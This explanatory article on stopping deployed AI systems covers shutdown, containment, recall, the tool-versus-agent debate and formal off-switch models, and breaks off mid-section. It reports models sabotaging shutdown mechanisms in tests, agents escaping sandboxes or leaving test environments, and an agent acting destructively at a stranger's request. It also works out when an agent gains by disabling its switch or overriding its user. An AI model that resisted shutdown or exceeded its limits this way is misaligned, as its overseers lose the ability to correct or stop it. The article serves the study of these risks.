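# Can a deployed AI system be switched off? The tool and agent analogies, containment and recall

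## What it means to switch off, contain or recall an AI system

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do serious harm and how people can prevent it. One of its central problems is how to stop a system that is already in use, which lawmakers have also taken up in the past few years. Disagreement about this problem tends to start from the everyday claim that computers are machines with plugs, so somebody could simply unplug an AI system that turned dangerous.

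Somebody could often switch off a deployed AI system. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article by Hall, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Vermeer thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial to engineer: "You literally unplug a cable." He calls a global cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do." The same software can be easy or almost impossible to switch off, depending on where it runs and who can reach it there.

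The claim that an AI system can be unplugged depends on whether the system would act to keep itself running and whether people could withdraw it even if it did nothing to stop them. A reassuring answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Researchers use the term *shutdown resistance* for behaviour that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown. The opposite property, *corrigibility*, means accepting correction and shutdown without working against them. The long debate over whether advanced AI is more like a tool or an agent is mostly about resistance, and it has little bearing on how many copies of a system exist or who depends on them.

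In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think better than people do. He allowed that people might still keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments," but thought people would feel humiliated even so. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, doubted that people would always know in time when to use the switch. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that when a machine handles incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

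In Wiener's examples, people have the power to act but lack the information they need to use it properly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because the patient gets no information about the body's position. Neither example involves rebellion, so Wiener's warning belongs to the question about people and would apply even to a machine with no tendency to resist.

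### What there is to stop

A factory can have one switch that shuts off every machine on the floor. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality." A running AI system has several parts, often in different places and controlled by different people.

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book trucks. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions itself. A *tool AI* answers or computes when someone asks and then takes no further action. The freight agent runs from a file of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The file does nothing until a server loads the weights into memory and starts an *instance*, one running copy of the model. A provider with many customers runs many instances from the same weights.

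Ordinary software around the instance passes text to the model, reads the reply and acts on it. This software holds *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to the company's email and booking accounts. Other firms' systems receive the bookings, and the dispatchers plan their day around them.

Ending an instance is easy but may not keep the system off, because a server can start another from the same weights file. Cutting the power to the machines stops every instance and any other work running on them, and requires access to the building or the cloud account. Deleting the weights prevents a restart if no other copy exists.

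The credentials are a more promising place to intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, builds on the distinction between a model and the program that runs it. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request. A program with access to the account executes the request and sends the email. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it. If someone changes the password on the freight company's booking account, the bookings end, whatever the model writes.

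This is probably the best argument for the unplugging claim. It holds only if, as Perez states, the agent cannot alter, disable or get around the controls. It also assumes that one person holds all the relevant keys, and usually nobody does. The model's developer can stop serving it, the freight company can close its accounts and the cloud operator can shut down machines. In Perez's analysis, each of them can stop only part of an agentic system.

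Halting an AI agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close each of them. A truck that the freight agent booked on Monday, for example, still arrives on Wednesday. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators lower heat and pressure in a set order because an abrupt stop can itself cause a release.

Stopping too readily is also a fault. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

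If the dispatchers have forgotten how to book trucks by hand, switching off the agent stops the trucks. *Dependence* is the harm people and institutions would suffer from losing a system they have come to rely on. It can keep a system running even when the software does not resist being switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might become catastrophes, describes how an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. Vermeer made a similar point to Hall about the *kill switch*, any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency. Vermeer said that even where one is trivial to build, incentives are "just not aligned" with using it.

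*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that the unplugging claim assumes that people will identify the danger in time, that they can reach the components involved, and that interrupting those components will not create a greater hazard. It expresses the capacity to intervene as *C* = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*), where the six factors are the ability to locate the dangerous process (*L*), the visibility of its behaviour (*O*), the availability of someone with effective authority (*A*), the ability to isolate components (*I*), the dependence of important functions on the system (*D*), and the availability of an independent fallback (*B*). The formula has no numbers behind it and does not specify how the factors combine, so it works as a checklist. Resistance by the system is not among the factors, and all six could be unfavourable even if the system did nothing to protect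 itself.

### Shutdown, containment and recall

*Shutdown* means stopping running instances. It leaves the weights where they are, so it is easy to reverse, including by accident or against someone's wishes.

*Containment* means keeping a system within set limits, so that it cannot reach or copy itself to places it has no permission to access. It applies before or during use and requires a boundary the system cannot get past. The usual boundary is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting other systems.

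Computer scientists have worked on such boundaries since 1973, when Butler Lampson posed the problem of confining a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it. Yampolskiy sets out Lampson's rules in *The AI containment problem*. A confined program must not call other programs, or, if it calls one that is not trusted, that program must be confined too. Two further rules deal with *covert channels*, which can leak information although nobody designed them for communication. Yampolskiy's example is a processor's cooling fan. He thinks long-term, secure confinement of AI is unlikely and hopes only that confinement will give researchers some more time.

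Lampson's rules are a poor fit for agents, which are useful because they call other programs. Once the freight agent has access to email, the boundary must include the email system, or the agent is not fully contained. Containment can also fail without an escape. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points to operators who grant broad access because it is convenient, and to users who act on what they read in a text-only window. Agents have also escaped. According to Perez, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox in July 2026 and reached the open internet.

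*Recall* means taking a released system out of use everywhere it runs. This requires someone to find every copy and someone to have authority over each one. The provider of a *hosted model*, which runs on servers the provider controls and which users reach over the internet, normally meets both conditions already. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a host can do, including monitoring and limiting use, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

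An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the release of such a model as irrevocable. It also describes watermarks that can identify a copy of the weights even after someone has modified them, but a watermark helps only a person who already has the copy to examine. A developer can also lose control of a model without choosing to release it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) groups weights leaked in a security breach with openly released ones, because in both cases the developer can no longer decommission the model.

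The European Union's AI Act makes part of this distinction in law. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a "recall" as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. It defines a "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market." In ordinary speech, withdrawing a system can mean recall, withdrawal in this legal sense, or both. The Act's 2026 amendment changed other parts of *Article 3* but not these two definitions.

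Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that reaches only half the copies is still a recall. They also depend on the term "deployer", which the Act defines as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist running a downloaded model at home is not a deployer, and it is at least unclear how far recall legally applies to that copy.

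Withdrawing a hosted model is nearly the same as recalling it, because once the provider closes access, neither new nor existing users can use the model. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it in minutes by taking down the download page, but recalling it would mean removing the copy from every machine that holds one.

### Four cases

Resistance and withdrawal vary separately, which gives four kinds of case.

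| | People could withdraw it | People could not withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not resist | A hosted chatbot, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew from all users in June 2026 | An open-weight model that only answers questions and that many people have downloaded |
| It resists | A hosted agent that interferes with a shutdown command while its provider controls the servers | An agent that runs on downloaded weights and copies itself to machines nobody is tracking |

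The open-weight model in the top row is as passive as a spreadsheet, but it may be impossible to recall because nobody has a list of the copies or authority over all of them. The hosted agent in the bottom row pursues a goal and resists shutdown, yet its provider may be able to stop it in seconds by cutting the power. Perez reviews laboratory experiments close to this second case, in which commercial models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish an assigned task. The sabotage took place inside a test environment and gave the models no control over the servers they ran on. Models that often resist in such tests are therefore not necessarily hard to withdraw, and withdrawing a model smoothly is no evidence that it would never resist.

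The rows are less fixed than they look in the table, since a system may resist shutdown in one situation and comply in another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems would resist when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. It argues that the stronger claim may need more evidence than existing experiments provide.

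Systems can also change columns. A hosted model moves to the right overnight if its weights are stolen, and it can move there over years as dependence on it grows, even if every copy stays on the provider's own servers. An agent might also cause the move itself through *self-replication*, setting up a working copy on other machines without human help. In that case the system's resistance would put it out of reach, and the provider would have to look for copies because cutting the power to its own servers would no longer be enough.

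## Tool or agent: the conceptual arguments

Google Maps plans routes better than most drivers can, and nobody expects it to resist being closed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that far more powerful AI could be just as passive. He made the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written after GiveWell had received repeated requests to evaluate the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). By AGI he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, and he objected that the institute simply assumed such a computer would be an agent.

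### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised from this with two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An agent then executes *A*. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of *A* and other actions that would also score well. The argument runs:

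1. In nearly all software, working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, and the same is probably true of intelligence in general.
2. Where the steps are separate, programmers can replace the execution with a display.
3. A program that only calculates and displays has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.
4. So an AGI could run as a tool, and would be far safer that way than as an agent.

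A program that displays its answer and stops has no ongoing task for a shutdown to interrupt. Karnofsky also argued that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work," because practically all existing software could run as one.

Some people had told Karnofsky that an AGI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Others thought that a tool would need to act in the world to gather data. He answered that his tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain to the user what to collect and why. A third group expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but he thought the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

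Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed the idea that displaying an answer is a harmless last step. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) starts from a short program Karnofsky had sketched, which scores every possible action and reports the winner. No real planner can check every action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route, so the answer depends on how the program searches as well as what it searches for. He gives the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers needed about 30 years and much new mathematics and code to show how to solve any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much stranger than a route planner.

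People may also be unable to understand or check the answers a tool displays. If someone asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to verify that the protein would fold as described. Either users must take such answers on faith, or designers must reward the program for answers that people find understandable, in which case it is choosing words for their effect on a reader.

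Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program can act only by displaying text. It reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure for AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, implement it by other means and automate more only after many good results. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts raw sensory data by combining a huge number of programs, and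 nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. AIXI can therefore optimise what it senses, but there was no known way to give it a goal about the outside world. Printing the policy in readable form would also require the program to work out which statements people will understand and which they will misread.

None of this shows that a tool would resist shutdown, and Yudkowsky did not say it would. He allowed that a planner of this kind might even be the best design. He objected that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody writes the mathematics. That criticism of the sketch seems right, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's comparison, because people can still switch off a badly specified tool, even one that gives disastrous advice.

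The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that sorts advanced AI into four types. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue a broad goal in the world. A *tool*, in Karnofsky's sense, has no goal. Oracles and genies pause between jobs, which gives people an obvious moment to stop them. But Bostrom thought the differences were smaller than they look, because if designers could make a genie preview the results of a command and ask for approval, they could do the same with a sovereign.

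Bostrom's case against tools starts from the premise that very capable software must search for solutions its makers have not thought of. His second premise is that a powerful search can turn up plans that pass the formal test but do harm. If the software also plans how to run its own search, those plans might include acquiring more computing power. Agent-like behaviour could therefore appear in a system even if nobody gave it a goal, and Bostrom suggested that it might be better to build agents on purpose than to let them emerge by accident. The dispute is about what the search does. Karnofsky pictured a search that only ranks options, while Bostrom pictured one that takes steps of its own to finish the ranking. If Bostrom is right, a tool could have a reason to avoid interruption, at least until it had finished its answer.

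In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gives a simpler argument for how a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan within the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the most capable one its owner has, so the best plan may well be to put the AI to work. The tool doesn't have to deceive anybody, because the owner reads the plan, sees that it makes sense and adds the execution step.

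### Intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed thinking about AI in terms of services, meaning tasks that AI systems perform. He thought both sides of this exchange were wrong to focus on a single machine with a mind. His main example is translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still end once it had translated the text.

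Drexler's argument depends on services being "bounded", meaning that each delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Protecting itself or gathering more resources would make a system worse at such a job, however intelligent it was. A large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new services, could do whatever people might want an AGI agent to do. So there is no need to build an AI with open-ended goals of its own, and little to gain from it.

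This also supplies an answer to the story of the patient. Let *U* measure how well things turn out for a client. A designer could have the system search for the message *m* with the highest expected value of *U* once the client has read it:

max over *m* of E[*U* | the client reads *m*]

That search favours manipulative messages whenever manipulation works. The designer could instead have it search for the plan *a* with the highest expected value of *U* on the assumption that the client carries it out:

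max over *a* of E[*U* | the client carries out *a*]

Here the system gains nothing by persuading the client to accept the plan, because the plan is scored as if the client will accept it. Drexler likewise argues that designers can optimise advice without optimising it to win acceptance. This approach removes one motive for manipulation, but somebody still has to define *U* and the client still has to understand the plan, so Yudkowsky's other difficulties remain.

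Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he saw stable, task-focused agents as one more product that AI services can develop. He thought competition in markets and on battlefields would push people to give AI systems tactical control, where reaction time matters. He thought the incentive was weak for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before they act on it.

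The premise most open to dispute is that open-ended agents offer little extra value. A firm might pay a great deal for a system it could tell to make money by any legal means and then leave alone. Drexler also said that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. And he noted that the organisations using AI services may pursue resources and self-preservation even if no service does. For example, a company that sells a translation system might object to someone turning it off.

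### The pressure to let software act

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since, supports this claim with two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence. "Want" in the title refers figuratively to pressure on the people who build and buy AI.

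The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person who checks each decision takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. In Gwern's example a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Making the software ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only about 1.8, and the person now takes up 91% of the time. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

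People may also stop contributing anything to the decisions. In "advanced chess," where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won.

The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human record contained. A system that can choose its own training examples may also need far fewer of them. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to *ε* falls from order 1/*ε* to order log(1/*ε*). Gwern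 adds that an agent can always behave as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. That conclusion assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument is that a world which restricts itself to tools is unstable, because agents deliver more of what users want, they also become more intelligent, and buyers under competition choose what works best. The premise about intelligence is the weaker one for the question of shutdown, because it uses "action" in a broad sense. Gwern counts it as an action when a network chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. Such choices may well improve a program without giving it any means or reason to interfere with a shutdown. The economic premise doesn't have this problem, because buyers who want software to book trucks or execute trades want actions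 in the ordinary sense.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that competition rewards removing human control. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of," and compare it with electricity and the internet. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. Control, as they use the term, includes monitoring, audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it misbehaves, and rules that give software only the access it needs, not just a person's approval of every step. They argue that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, that ordinary engineering methods can supply the control, and that the effects of AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If they are right, keeping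 AI under control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply, calls the belief that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong." It also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's inference from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from continuity to normality. The objection has some force, because a technology can spread slowly and still end up hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor's commercial premise is easier to defend where errors are visible and the firm pays for them, as with a self-driving car that hits someone, than where the damage falls on other people or takes years to appear.

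### What the spread of agents refutes

In April 2023, Ben West's online forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked whether anyone could yet judge who was right in the 2012 debate. It called Karnofsky's claim a helpful and relatively concrete prediction. The prediction looked quite good at the time, because language models could write essays, code and legal summaries, and they mostly did so when asked and then stopped.

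It looks much worse at the end of 2026, when models commonly work as agents, alone or in teams. Gwern's economic premise has held up. The companies could have sold better question-answering systems and left the acting to people, but they put great effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the obvious explanation that agents make business sense and users want them. Many agents still ask for human approval before they take certain steps, but users can now often switch this off.

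The prediction about which systems people would build has failed. Karnofsky's claim about safety was that if a system only calculates and displays results, it has no reason to deceive. The spread of agents can't refute that claim, because agents do more than calculate and display. It can make the claim less useful, because the claim now describes a smaller share of the systems people run.

Karnofsky's premise that calculation and execution are separable has had some support. The same model weights can serve a chatbot or a truck-booking agent, depending on the software around them. But this separability also weakens the tool position, because if a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by deleting the execution step, another programmer can put it back.

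The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a more serious objection to separability. It argues that wanting docile AI isn't enough to produce it, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is a test in which OpenAI's o1 model went outside its test environment to repair a broken task. If this kind of persistence is in the weights, the model would still have the tendency after the execution step was deleted, though it would lose the means to act on it. Whether training reliably produces this tendency has to be tested by experiment and can't be settled by defining "tool".

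As of 2026, Drexler's position holds up better than Karnofsky's. An agent that books tomorrow's trucks and then stops is a bounded service, even though it plans and acts, whereas an agent with standing orders to keep freight costs down indefinitely is not. For shutdown, the length and openness of the task may matter more than whether the system acts at all. Gwern's argument gives no reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. That conclusion also requires the premise that an agent does better at its task by staying on, which is the subject of the formal models in the next section.

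### Scientist AI

Some researchers still want to build AI as a tool rather than an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would try only to explain what it observes. They object to training AI to imitate or please people, because people have goals and protect themselves, and an AI that imitates them may learn to do both.

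The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. The system keeps many theories in play and weights each by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | theory, question) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and disagree about whether a drug is safe, the system should report the uncertainty. It would have no preference about which answer turned out to be true, and so no reason to change the world, or to keep itself running, in order to make one true.

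Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail around agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate passed a threshold. This proposal is much more careful than Karnofsky's, partly because it specifies what the system should compute. It also doesn't depend on a forecast that tools will dominate, since the guardrail is designed for a world in which other people are running agents.

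The main objection, from Gwern, is that if agents are more useful, companies will build them whether or not a safe alternative exists. A short program could even turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would most probably achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. The proposal therefore needs rules or agreements about what people may connect to Scientist AI. The objection applies less to using Scientist AI as a guardrail, since a company could add one to an agent it was going to sell anyway. But a guardrail that checks every action also slows the agent down, as the human overseer does in Gwern's argument.

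### Hard to unplug without wanting anything

All these arguments are about what an AI system would do. Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, looked instead at the mechanics of unplugging when officials at the British Foreign Office asked whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023) treats the system's motives as a separate question and describes six properties that make something hard to unplug, a condition Sourbut calls "un-unpluggability." Most of the examples are unrelated to AI, and several are not living things.

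The first is *rapidity*. A flash flood can arrive before anyone closes the gates, even if the gates work. Pandemics spread more slowly, but institutions also respond to them slowly. Sourbut's AI example is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research and so gain power faster than people can react. He thinks quicker ways to shut down servers would help only slightly.

*Imperceptibility* has the same result for a different reason. A pathogen can persist unnoticed in an animal population, and coup plotters conceal their plans until they are ready. People may fail to notice how powerful a system has become, or they may know how powerful it is but fail to see the harm it is doing. Sourbut tentatively suggests social media's effect on society as an example of the second kind.

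*Robustness* means that unplugging the system is itself difficult. The internet and ant colonies keep working when parts of them fail. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and they plan explicitly for someone cutting the power to a machine. The better they do this, the less unplugging a machine helps to stop the system. Anyone who wants to stop such a system has to find and deal with every part that can keep it running. Sourbut writes that it is unclear how to mitigate this.

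The fourth property is *dependence*, the freight company's problem in the previous section. Large banks are the standard example, and governments rescue them because so much else would fail with them. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first practical difficulties with AI, and thought that emotional attachment might matter as much as money. The withdrawals of deployed models, covered later, give some evidence on this.

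*Defence* is the ability to strike back at people who try to disable something, or to deter them from trying. A dangerous animal may bite, governments have armies, and large companies have lawyers and public relations departments. An AI system might use cyberattacks or persuasion. Defence is the property closest to what the agent debate is about, but people can also defend a system that does nothing to protect itself. For example, a company could go to court to keep a profitable model running while the model only answered questions.

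The last property is *expansionism*, which includes copying, spreading and growth. Sourbut singles it out because it is a common way to acquire the others. Wildfires, invasive weeds and computer viruses spread without intent, and often people can only wait until the fuel runs out or learn to live with the result. Software is easy to copy, so an AI system can spread whether it copies itself or people copy it.

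In Sourbut's account, just one of these properties can be enough to make a system hard to switch off. Designers have their own reasons to make a system fast, robust and widely used, so it can gain those properties without seeking them. Sourbut thought that imperceptibility, defence and expansion were more likely to come from AI that understands its own situation, although mistakes or malice could also produce them. The examples show that un-unpluggability doesn't require a mind, but not how far any particular AI system has the six properties, and Sourbut offers no way to measure them.

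Most of these properties could therefore persist even if Karnofsky was right and every AI system only displayed answers. *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans and escape before its operators noticed. But its first point, which would also apply to a tool, is that companies run the strongest models in their own datacentres and don't want to shut down a source of revenue.

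Sourbut also asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it?", though he says he has not worked this question out in detail. Everybody who benefits from a system has some reason to oppose its removal. Sourbut compares this to energy and the climate, where even fairly clear evidence of harm has not produced agreement on what to give up, and he expects agreement to be harder where the danger is less certain. At the freight company from the previous section, "we" might be the developer, who would lose a customer, or the managers, who would lose a week of deliveries. It might also be the people living near the depot, who could have the best reason to want the agent switched off but have no account they could close to do so.

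## Formal models of when a system would prevent its own shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, though people who dismiss the worry often assume it does. An agent that stops running usually fails at whatever it was doing, so staying on is useful to it whatever its goal is. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and others, 2016) explains that this applies even to a robot that is otherwise indifferent to whether it lives or dies.

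The argument depends on the word "usually". Formal models replace it with exact conditions.

### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent and leaving it unfinished is worth 0. The agent estimates a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would take time and effort that reduce the payoff by 2. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if the agent leaves the switch alone and 100 − 2 = 98 if it disables the switch. An agent that always chooses the highest expected value will therefore disable it.

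For a task worth *V*, a chance of shutdown *p* and a cost *c*, disabling the switch is better when *V* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to

*pV* > *c*

In the example, 10 is greater than 2. The agent would leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown were below 2%.

An agent that doesn't know about the switch effectively treats *p* as zero. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that shows no sign of knowing that people could shut it down and has no means of preventing them. The chance of shutdown also depends on how long the job lasts. If people switch an agent off on 1% of days, its expected loss from shutdown on a one-day job worth 100 is only 1, so it would do worse by giving up 2 to disable the switch. On a ten-day job worth the same, the chance of shutdown before the end is about 9.6%, so the agent would do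 better by disabling the switch. This is one reason to prefer the bounded tasks that Drexler recommended.

Security measures can also make the inequality fail. If an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability *q*, the agent gains from trying only when *qpV* > *c*. If *q* is 0.1, the expected gain in the first example falls from 10 to 1, which is less than the cost.

The inequality also assumes that shutdown is worth nothing to the agent. If shutdown is worth *S*, the condition becomes *p*(*V* − *S*) > *c*, and an agent for which *S* equals *V* has no reason to resist. Finally, even if an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, as Omohundro argues, it may have stronger reasons not to, because it may care about things other than the task. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his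 goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to reverse the incentive by changing the agent's goal. In their *off-switch game*, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

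Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. So the robot does best by letting the human decide.

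Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human and π(*U*) the probability that the human allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. If the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

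Real overseers make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the overseer stops a good action, and also the chance that the overseer allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring beats acting only while the overseer's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the overseer makes mistakes less often than the robot would. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the overseer's error rate has to be below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement.

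The result holds only if the robot is unsure what is good for the human and treats a press of the switch as evidence about that. If presses were random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two. Too much uncertainty makes the robot useless, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The model is also incomplete, because it makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the human's preferences in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

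Later work has mostly made the result look more fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI have different information, which gives the AI new reasons to disable the switch. For example, a freight agent that knows a road is closed might expect a dispatcher who doesn't know this to stop a sensible detour.

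Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that an assistant can do better by not asking its user, even if her answers are rarely misleading. In the example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, and thinks the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this only to 40.5, even if her answer always reflects what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better not to ask. The threshold is low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, whereas a correct refusal saves only 5.

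People misreport what they want, sometimes even to themselves. Whether the assistant defers therefore depends on its initial beliefs, and an assistant with strange initial beliefs might confidently override its user. This is a serious problem for the off-switch game, which was supposed to make an agent safe without anyone having to specify its goal correctly. Neth argues that specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

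### Making an agent indifferent

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

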